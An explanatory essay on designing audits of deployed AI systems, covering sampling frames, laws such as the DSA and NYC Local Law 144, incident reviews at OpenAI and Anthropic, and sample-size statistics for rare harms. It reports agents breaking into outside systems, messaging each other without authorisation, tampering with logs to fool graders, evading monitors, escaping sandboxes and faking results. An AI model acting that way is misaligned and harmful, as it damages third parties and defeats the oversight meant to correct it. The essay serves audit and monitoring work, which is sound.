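# Designing audits of deployed AI systems: what to sample, when to inspect, and which settings get missed

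## What an audit of a deployed AI system does

An audit of a deployed AI system is a systematic inspection of the system and the organisation running it, ending in a stated conclusion that other people can rely on. A system is deployed once people use it for real work, whether they are the public, a business customer's staff or the developer's own engineers. A widely used chatbot produces far more conversations than any auditor could read, so the auditor inspects a small sample and uses it to draw conclusions about the rest.

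Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than financial statements, consumer products or food supply chains. They divide auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring some property of the system or the company. Both require a standard, and because the choice of standard can decide the result, an audit conclusion that leaves it out is hard to use. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and argued that the tool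 discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores met a different test of fairness, calibration across groups.

Two neighbouring activities are often called auditing. One is pre-release evaluation, in which evaluators put questions or scenarios to a model and the developer uses the results to decide whether to release it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes this work as hurried. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, such work often needs 20 or more. More time would help, but evaluators would still choose the situations, and users bring tasks that nobody thought to test. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which researchers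 call evaluation awareness. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence on safety. That seems fair, but the results come from a model in a test, before it could harm the public.

The other practice closely related to auditing is continuous monitoring, in which software checks the live system for problems such as configuration drift and alerts the operator. Brundage and colleagues want to combine it with periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, and with reviews triggered by a new release or a serious incident. Vadlamani and colleagues go further and treat auditing itself as continuous statistical monitoring of whether a system breaks set limits. They have a point, since an audit conclusion can be out of date within days or weeks. But monitoring software covers only what somebody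 has connected it to, so an independent auditor still has to check what was left out.

### What auditors inspect, and who the auditors are

The smallest thing an auditor inspects is a record, which is either one conversation or the log of one run by an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools). The auditor can learn from a record what happened in a single case, but seldom why the operator failed to prevent it. An auditor can also inspect a whole product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, by pooling many records and looking for patterns.

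The largest unit an audit can examine is the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work at this level to avoid what they call abstraction errors, which are wrong conclusions that come from treating one component as the whole. A model can pass every test while the company secures it poorly, and a model that is never released can still do damage from inside the company. But an auditor working at this level may spend the whole engagement on policies and meetings and never see a harmful record. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, is meant to prevent this. It requires auditors to examine the provider's internal controls and also check compliance directly, and to run their own tests where they have reasonable doubts.

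As for who inspects, Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by what they can see:

- Internal teams can examine the model's inner workings and the training process.
- Outside firms under contract usually get documentation and controlled testing.
- Regulators fall somewhere between those two, with access to documents or logs.
- Independent researchers and ordinary users see only inputs and outputs, yet they often run into behaviour that controlled tests do not bring out.

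Auditors with closer ties to a company tend to be less independent. Internal auditors work for the company they inspect. The company usually pays outside firms, and even those that refuse payment can depend on it for access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Regulators have fewer such ties. The European Commission, for example, can now examine the functions behind ChatGPT, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

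Embedded evaluators are a newer kind of inspector, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026. NPR pointed out that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote its tools to companies.

### How much of the harm an audit finds

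Suppose a company's AI assistant works in two settings, a consumer chat app and private clouds, which are computing environments that business customers control. A setting is any place or condition in which a system acts. In one year, the app produces 600,000 conversations and the private clouds produce 100,000. Each conversation is one record. If 1,000 records contain harm, such as dangerous medical advice, with 600 in the app and 400 in the private clouds, then the harm's prevalence, the share of records that contain it, is 0.1% in the app and 0.4% in the private clouds.

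The company holds the app's logs, and each business customer holds its own. An auditor the company hires receives only the app's logs. These logs form the frame, the list of settings and records the auditor can sample from. The frame includes 86% of the traffic, but its coverage, the share of harmful events that fall inside it, is only 60%.

The auditor draws 5% of the frame at random, or 30,000 conversations, of which about 30 are harmful. The reviewers' detection rate, the probability that they recognise a harmful record when they inspect it, is 80%, so they find about 24 of the year's 1,000 harmful events.

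share of harm found = coverage × probability of selection × detection rate

0.60 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.024, or 2.4%

The multiplication holds on average if each factor is a rate among the harmful events that passed the previous step. The second factor is therefore the chance that a harmful record in the frame is selected. Under random selection, this equals the 5% of records that the auditor reads. An auditor who follows up complaints or risk scores may find a much larger share of the harmful records while reading the same number overall. When these rates differ between settings, the auditor has to calculate the product for each setting and take an average weighted by each setting's share of the harm.

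An audit that finds 2.4% of the events will almost certainly miss any one victim's case, but it can be good enough for counting. Because the auditor sampled at random with a known probability, the 24 finds give an estimate of 24 ÷ (0.05 × 0.80) = 600 harmful conversations, which is the true number in the app. Another draw might easily turn up 19 or 29 by chance, for an estimate of 475 or 725. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would still miss the other 400 events, and nothing in the sample would show that they exist.

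| What the auditor changes | Harmful events found | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 2.4% |
| Reviewers recognise every harmful record | 30 | 3.0% |
| Reviewers read the whole frame, at 80% detection | 480 | 48% |
| Reviewers read the whole frame and miss nothing | 600 | 60% |
| Frame includes the private clouds; still 30,000 records, at 80% detection | about 34 | 3.4% |

Perfect reviewers would find six more harmful events. Giving auditors access to the private clouds adds ten, with the same amount of reading. The 400 harmful events outside the original frame have no chance of being selected, so reviewers can't find them however much they read or however well they are trained. The fourth row is therefore the most that extra reading or training can achieve within that frame.

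The wider frame in the last row spreads a fixed amount of reading more thinly, so in this example an auditor finds more harmful cases with it only if harm is more prevalent in the private clouds than in the app. Getting access to customers' logs also costs money and uses up goodwill, which the table leaves out. But an auditor who wants to state a total for the company needs those logs, because prevalence is unknown in a setting that nobody has looked at.

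The Commission's regulation divides the problem differently, requiring auditors to assess three risks. Inherent risk comes from the nature and use of the service. Control risk is the chance that the provider's controls fail to prevent or correct a misstatement in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses a relevant misstatement. Applied to harmful events instead of misstatements, detection risk would include events outside the frame, events the auditor did not draw and events a reviewer misjudged, so it is not simply one minus the detection rate. In the example it would be 97.6%, even though reviewers are right four times out of five.

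The regulation's article on sampling bars the provider from interfering with the choice of sample. The sample must represent the whole audited period and, where appropriate, account for changes to the service, personalised versions of it, and groups such as minors. The auditor must justify the sample's size and the sampling method in the report. These conditions are sensible, but they mostly concern how to sample data the auditor already has.

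### Audits that laws require and companies promise

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is the oldest of the current schemes. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the nation. An employer may use an automated tool to make or substantially assist employment decisions only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the previous year. The auditor looks for unequal effects by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish the results. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, city guidance does not require the employer to act on them.

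Enforcement has been weak, as the state comptroller reported in December 2025, but that may soon change. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which issues the guidance on the law.

In the European Union, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit at least once a year at their own expense. Each audited period must begin by the time the previous one ends, leaving no gaps. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reported that ChatGPT came under this duty on 31 August 2026, the first AI chatbot to do so. The first audited period starts four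 months after the Commission's notification, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish the report, so ChatGPT's first audit report may not arrive until about the beginning of 2028.

The scope of the ChatGPT audit is less clear than its timing. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the audit duty now applies to its search function. OpenAI counts 159.1 million monthly users of that function in the EU, which is only part of ChatGPT's total user base. If auditors read the designation narrowly, the audit would exclude conversations in which the model answers without searching the web.

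Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent third party to conduct an audit every year from 1 January 2028. The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie payment to the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no such audit requirement in California or New York law, and lists penalties under the Illinois act of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

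The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, which includes how the developer manages risks from its internal use of the models, a setting that consumer-facing rules miss. However, the section addresses catastrophic harm, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A year of dangerous medical advice to 1,000 separate people would not qualify. The act also does not require the auditor to read any conversations or agent logs.

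The fourth scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is only a promise. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor or single testing method. The reported terms set no interval for the outside audits, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

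## Listing every setting where the system runs

An auditor using any of these four schemes needs a list of the settings where the company's models run. The company's product list is the obvious start, but it leaves out staff use, training and testing. Several of the most serious incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened during testing.

A better starting point is computing time, which every use of a model consumes. Suppose a company's servers process 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in one month, and the logs on the auditor's list account for 93 billion. The company should be able to explain where the other 7 billion came from. This method fails for models that people download, because their use doesn't involve the company's servers. Contracts with cloud operators, evaluation firms and early-access customers can lead the auditor to records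 held outside the company. A full list of model versions also helps, since a company may run models that it never releases.

### Nine settings and their records

The table gives the usual pattern for a large AI company. Contracts and retention periods vary, so an auditor would have to confirm each row.

| Setting | What records exist | Who can usually see them |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Conversations, account details and complaints; less for chats that users delete | The AI company |
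| Developer access, where other firms' software calls the model | Requests and replies, often for a limited period | The AI company sees the requests; the other firm sees what its users did with the replies |
| Customers whose data the AI company does not retain | Counts, billing data and perhaps alerts from a live screen; no text once the model has replied | Only the customer, if it keeps logs |
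| Third-party clouds | The cloud operator's usage data and the customer's own logs | The cloud operator and the customer; the AI company may see little beyond totals |
| Downloaded models | Whatever the person running the model keeps | That person |
| Internal use | Coding sessions, agent logs and staff chats | The AI company's security and research teams |
| Training runs | Practice attempts, the tasks themselves and the scoring rules | The AI company's research teams |
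| Test environments | Transcripts, scores and network logs | The AI company's evaluation teams |
| Contractors' systems | Transcripts and network logs, often in two places | The contractor and the AI company, each with a part |

For training runs, an auditor can inspect the tasks as well as the model's attempts at them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in production use for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring rules that a model could cheat.

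An agent may try to change its own logs. OpenAI found that some of its models had tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to fool automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read, but an auditor should still ask where a log is stored and whether the agent could write to it.

The main difficulty in listing settings outside the company is that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), reports complaints about this from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. A developer doesn't learn how a customer uses its model unless the customer monitors that use and shares what it finds.

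Workshop participants also raised the problem of employees who have an approved AI tool at work but ask a chatbot some questions from a personal account. The AI company holds those conversations as consumer chat and the employer has no record of them, so an audit of the employer's AI use would miss them. Rao and colleagues collected views and did not measure how often this happens, but the gap seems plausible.

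They sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays up
- human factors, such as the quality of outputs and their transparency to people
- security
- compliance with laws and standards
- large-scale impacts on people

An auditor can pair these six with the nine settings and check whether anyone monitors each of the 54 combinations. A company may say it monitors developer access when it watches only for outages and attacks.

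### Conditions within one product

Risk can also vary widely within a single setting. The same chatbot may behave differently in another language, late in a long session, with memory switched on, with access to tools, or when the user is a child. Language matters partly because much safety training and screening relies on English, so a harmful reply in a less common language may be more likely and harder to catch. Tools matter because an agent that can run code or send email can do damage that a text-only chatbot can't. Age is hard to record because a company knows it only if the user states it or software estimates it, and minors who claim to be adults end up in the wrong group.

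In preliminary experiments after its July 2026 incident (described below), OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure it had no permission to touch. It found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of a released product. If this result holds up, auditors can learn very little from a product's clean records about how the same model behaves in a research environment.

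OpenAI's models were also more likely to probe the limits of their environment the longer they could work on a task. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in unauthorised messages to one another. An auditor who recorded language and age, but not whether any model had solved the task, would have missed the condition that best distinguished the problem cases from the rest.

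Memory makes a system harder to audit because it changes what auditors need to record. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that many audits test a model with no memory of the user, in situations researchers made up. A system that adapts to its user has no single stable behaviour to test, because its replies depend on what the user has said before. The harm may come from the pattern of replies rather than any one of them. In one of her examples, a user at first enjoys food recommendations that draw on their culture but later finds them reductive. Each recommendation on its own would look harmless to a reviewer.

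Cha adds that two people from the same demographic group may take the same reply in opposite ways, so group averages can hide the harm, and that a person's view may change over time. She limits the argument to experiential harms, which users can recognise and report. Her position paper doesn't measure how many such harms ordinary audits miss. But the point about memory seems right, and it also applies to harms that outsiders would recognise, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusion over several weeks. To find those, an auditor has to link conversations by account and see what the system had stored about the user at each point.

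Five languages, three session lengths, memory on or off, tools on or off, and adult or minor users already make 120 combinations for one product, more than any auditor could examine carefully. It takes less work to have the company label every record with these conditions. The auditor can then at least count how much traffic falls under each condition and see which ones nobody has examined.

### What OpenAI's 99.9% left out

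In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intends. The monitor, also an AI model, read everything the coding agent saw and did, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Staff received the more serious cases for review within 30 minutes.

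The 99.9% figure was a share of traffic from the coding agents that OpenAI's own staff used. It excluded customers' use, as well as training runs and evaluations, which OpenAI calls research workloads. OpenAI later wrote that its monitoring had historically focused on internal coding rather than on research workloads. A reader who thought the figure covered all of OpenAI's internal use would have been badly misled.

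Even within internal coding, an auditor should examine the traffic that OpenAI did not monitor, which came mainly from bespoke or local setups. If staff ran a million coding sessions in a month, up to 1,000 would go unread, and these would be the unusual ones. OpenAI must have had some way to count this traffic, and the auditor should ask what it was.

Four months later, agents in one of OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, during an evaluation of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. An auditor who inspected only OpenAI's products could not have sampled a relevant record.

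OpenAI did notice problems in the test environment, though. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages with other agents, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to the same evaluation. On-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, another alert led responders to a serious compromise of a shared internal service. They took the service offline, revoked credentials and put fixes in place, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

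Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. The investigation that connected the two events began only on 19 July, when another alert flagged activity against OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in. By 20 July OpenAI had evidence that its agents might be responsible.

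Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier signals as warnings that the company missed or did not act on. This is fair, particularly for the June alert, when staff found the cause and let the evaluation continue. Nobody had routinely monitored the agents' reasoning in these tests, which left a gap in coverage. But the people who received alerts also needed a rule for when to stop a run.

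OpenAI is now extending its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also now expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

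That claim is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own system on an incident whose details it already knew, and it acknowledges that hindsight has improved its reviews. Paging the security team would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the evaluation. On 27 June the alert was genuine and the staff understood roughly where it came from, so the new rule about pausing might have made more difference than the extra monitoring.

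Outside reviewers also worked with a limited frame. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* notes that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had access to only some of the company's data for its 91-page report on the intrusion.

### Why Anthropic's first review missed an incident

OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting the search.

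All of the incidents took place in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that these environments had no internet connection. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had detected the activity. An audit that relied on complaints would have missed these incidents, whereas in the Hugging Face case the victim was the first to know.

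In August, a fourth incident turned up, dating from January and involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains that its first review was meant to cover the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, including the one from January.

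The January run was not on the list of settings to review, so no reviewer examined it. Anthropic started the list from a belief about which environments could reach the internet. This made such a gap more likely, because mistaken beliefs about internet access had caused the incidents. An auditor who lists only the settings where harm seems possible will tend to repeat the company's mistakes about where harm can occur.

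Anthropic discovered that its first collection was missing a set of transcripts when it gathered the material again to share with METR, an outside reader. An auditor can deliberately check for such gaps by asking two teams to list the same records separately and then comparing the lists.

The company then ran a much broader scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that this scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

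This is much stronger evidence than the first review, but it supports a narrower claim than "nothing else went wrong". The scan's first stage could only flag transcripts with traces of internet access, so it might have missed damage inside Anthropic's own network. The scan also covered many of the non-cyber evaluations, but not all. How well a two-stage scan can show that nothing else happened also depends on how often each stage misses problems, which the next section covers.

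A reader can examine a record and still not recognise the harm. Anthropic tested whether its new chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the incidents after the fact. They would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This is relevant to OpenAI's claim too, because its monitoring examines the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch these behaviours reliably in its tests.

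In its August account of its changes, Anthropic conceded that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify network isolation before each evaluation and monitor runs continuously. Its offline monitoring also covers most other forms of internal agent use.

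Those partners belong on an auditor's list, as do government testers. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic left the incident out of its assessment of the other four and said it planned to examine the incident's transcripts separately.

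### Inspecting what nobody declared

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and checked the nuclear material it had declared there. Their agreement covered all nuclear material in the country and let the agency ask for special inspections elsewhere, but the agency kept to the declared sites. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors already knew well, in buildings they had not visited.

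The agency's board responded in 1997 by approving the model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. A state that does so must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit places beyond the declared facilities and take environmental samples, such as swabs of dust, which can reveal undeclared material.

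For a state with the Protocol in force, the agency may therefore conclude that all nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. For a state with only the older type of comprehensive agreement, its conclusion generally covers just the declared material. An AI auditor could likewise limit its conclusions to "the settings the company listed" unless someone had independently searched for others.

An AI equivalent of the Protocol would have companies declare every model they run, including those they don't plan to release, and every kind of work that uses one. A deleted log may leave very little evidence, though, whereas uranium leaves traces in dust for years. Computing time is probably the nearest substitute for those traces, but the company usually measures it. The Protocol is also voluntary, and states have declined it or stopped applying it.

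METR has already done part of this by assessing whole companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down.

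A company's most capable agents may work inside it for months before the public sees them, so an assessment tied to their release may come too late. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its release. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this argument, because the model mainly responsible was never going to be released.

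METR's later study of Anthropic's research is another example. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models accounted for much of the company's faster progress. The models finished training between July and October 2026, and a schedule organized by release would not have listed them. A company-wide view also covers incidents from many settings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 in the Frontier Risk Report, including sandbox escapes (agents leaving a closed test environment) and faked results. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically.

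In terms of the nuclear comparison, however, METR still worked mostly from what the companies declared. Each company could redact its non-public information, and could withdraw silently at any point before approving that information's release. METR mentioned redactions in the public report only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

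The exception was a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Even so, a company's list of monitored settings would not show that a monitor can be disabled or fooled, so a setting on the list can still go unwatched.

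### Settings that auditors may have to leave unread

There are good reasons to keep auditors out of some settings. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes committed against them, and businesses use chatbots to work on contracts and unreleased products. Rao and colleagues cite work on the sensitivity of therapy apps. They also report two legal obstacles to sharing activity logs. The logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and the company's privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. Each additional copy of a conversation also increases the risk of a leak.

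A company might try to detect personal harms by learning more about each user, including what that user finds harmful. Cha also argues that this would be unfair to people in marginalised groups, who would carry most of the burden because they would have to reveal more about themselves and do more of the explaining.

Still, a promise that nobody will read their conversations appeals to people with something to hide. A customer whose data the AI company doesn't retain could be a fraud ring or a hospital protecting its patients' privacy. So it matters how much an auditor can learn without reading the conversations.

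It seems that auditors can learn quite a lot about agents without reading their conversations. The alerts that OpenAI received in June and July, for example, came from network activity, a failing service and unusual calls between internal systems. Anthropic says it could have found its problem sooner by checking all the routes to the internet before the evaluations, or by reviewing network logs more thoroughly. Even where the conversations are off limits, an auditor can ask for such logs, along with the number and length of sessions and the tools that the agents used.

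The auditor can also check settings, including whether a customer's safety filters are on, whether a live screen runs before the company discards the text, and who receives the screen's alerts. The auditor can write test messages to see whether the screen works, without exposing any user.

Harmful text is much harder to find this way. Dangerous medical advice, for example, produces the same network traffic as good advice. Software that reads conversations and reports only grouped results, such as the share that concern medication, can partly solve this. Rao and colleagues describe it as a way of managing the privacy problem and cite Clio, a monitoring tool whose developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. Narrower groups can reveal rare harms that broad ones hide, but they can also expose individuals. Even without names, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can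 be enough to identify its user. If the company keeps no text, the software has to run before deletion or on the customer's own copy.

The Additional Protocol handles similar conflicts through a provision called managed access. A state may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs, as long as the inspectors can still do what they need to give credible assurance. An AI auditor could make a comparable arrangement with a hospital that runs a model in its private cloud. The hospital would run the auditor's screen on its own logs, a clinician bound by the hospital's confidentiality rules would read the flagged records, and the auditor would take away only the counts. The auditor would have to confirm that the screen had run on all the logs, for instance by comparing the number of records with the cloud operator's usage data. This takes time and money for each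 customer, so an auditor could probably do it for only a few.

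## Sampling records when harm is rare

Once auditors have a setting's logs, they must decide how many records to read. A few hundred are enough when harm is common. If 5% of conversations contain bad advice, a random sample of 400 will include about 20 of those conversations. But some of the conversations that matter most are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 1 in 10,000 messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. An auditor who read 400 random messages would have about a 4% chance of seeing one, and harmful replies to such messages must be rarer still.

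### How many records to read

The sample size follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If the prevalence is p, a record drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent records are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful record has to bring that probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

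At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 records. Each tenfold fall in prevalence requires about ten times as many records, from 299 at 1 in 100 to almost 300,000 at 1 in 100,000. The size of the frame hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so at 1 in 10,000 an auditor needs about 30,000 records whether the product has a million conversations or a billion.

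Reviewing 30,000 records at five minutes each takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one reviewer. Reviewers also miss some harm. If they recognise 80% of harmful records, p in the formula becomes 0.8p and the auditor needs to sample about 37,400 records.

An auditor who has read n records and found no harm can use the formula in reverse. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, the highest prevalence consistent with this result at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After zero cases in 3,000 records, the prevalence could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 harmful conversations a month in a product with 100 million. Meta likewise publishes only an upper limit on prevalence for violations that its reviewers very rarely find on Facebook and Instagram.

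### Records from the same user or agent run

The formula treats every record as an independent chance of seeing harm. Conversations with the same user are seldom independent, because people return to the same topics and the chatbot may repeat the same mistake. The steps of one agent run share a task, and runs in the same test environment share its faults. The six runs that Anthropic found in its first review came from three incidents.

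Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of records from each user or run, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those records are, from 0 (no more alike than records from different users or runs) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would be equally informative.

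Suppose the auditor's 30,000 conversations come from 1,500 users, with 20 from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the effective sample is about 4,500. If reviewers find no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 1 in 1,500 instead of 1 in 10,000. An auditor seldom knows ρ for a rare harm, since measuring it takes several cases. A cautious auditor would set ρ to 1 and count users instead of conversations, which gives a limit of 1 in 500 here.

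Drawing one conversation from each of 30,000 users avoids the problem but underrepresents heavy users, because each of their conversations has a smaller chance of selection. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each sampled conversation by its user's total number of conversations, so one from a user with 50 counts 50 times. For harms that build up over weeks, it is better to draw users at random and read everything each of them wrote. This gives a share of users, which can differ a lot from the share of conversations.

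### A million records and 4,000 reviews

Most auditors can't read 30,000 records, so they look for ways to use a smaller budget well. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 records, 100 of them harmful, and the auditor can pay for 4,000 reviews. For simplicity, assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the records are independent.

A simple random sample of 4,000 contains 0.4 harmful records on average. Two audits in three would find none at all.

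Suppose the company has an automatic screen that flags records for closer review. It flags 10,000 records, of which 80 are harmful, and leaves 990,000 unflagged, of which 20 are harmful. The auditor can use stratified sampling, treating these as two groups, or strata, and sampling them at different rates. Meta does this for some types of violation. If people see more of these violations in Groups than in the main Feed, Meta samples views in Groups at a higher rate.

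The auditor splits the budget equally. Reading 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged records should turn up about 16 harmful ones. Each flagged record had a one in five chance of selection, so each find stands for five, and the 16 project to 80. This is weighting by inverse selection probability:

estimated harmful records = sum, over the harmful records found, of 1 ÷ (probability of selection)

Chance could easily move the estimate for the flagged group to 45 or 115, but it is still useful. The auditor learns much less about the unflagged group. The other 2,000 reviews cover only one in 495 of its records, so there is a 96% chance that they miss all 20 harmful ones. If the auditor finds none, the rule of three still allows up to 3 ÷ 2,000 × 990,000 = 1,485 harmful records in that group. If the auditor finds one, it counts as 495 and raises the estimate for the company to 575. The estimates are right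 on average over many audits, but any single one will be either about 20 too low or hundreds too high.

| Flagged records read | Unflagged records read | Harmful records the auditor can expect to find | Upper limit for the unflagged group if none turn up there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 32 | None |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 2,970 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 1,485 |
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.08 | 743 |

The screen in this example caught 80% of the harm, but the auditor's evidence is also consistent with a screen that caught only about 5% (80 of 1,565 cases). Even if the screen had caught 99 of the 100 cases, finding none in 2,000 unflagged records would give the same upper limit of 1,485 missed cases. A screen is therefore a good way to find cases, but the auditor has to read unflagged records to show that few remain. To bring the limit down to 100, the auditor would have to read 29,700 of them and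 find no harm.

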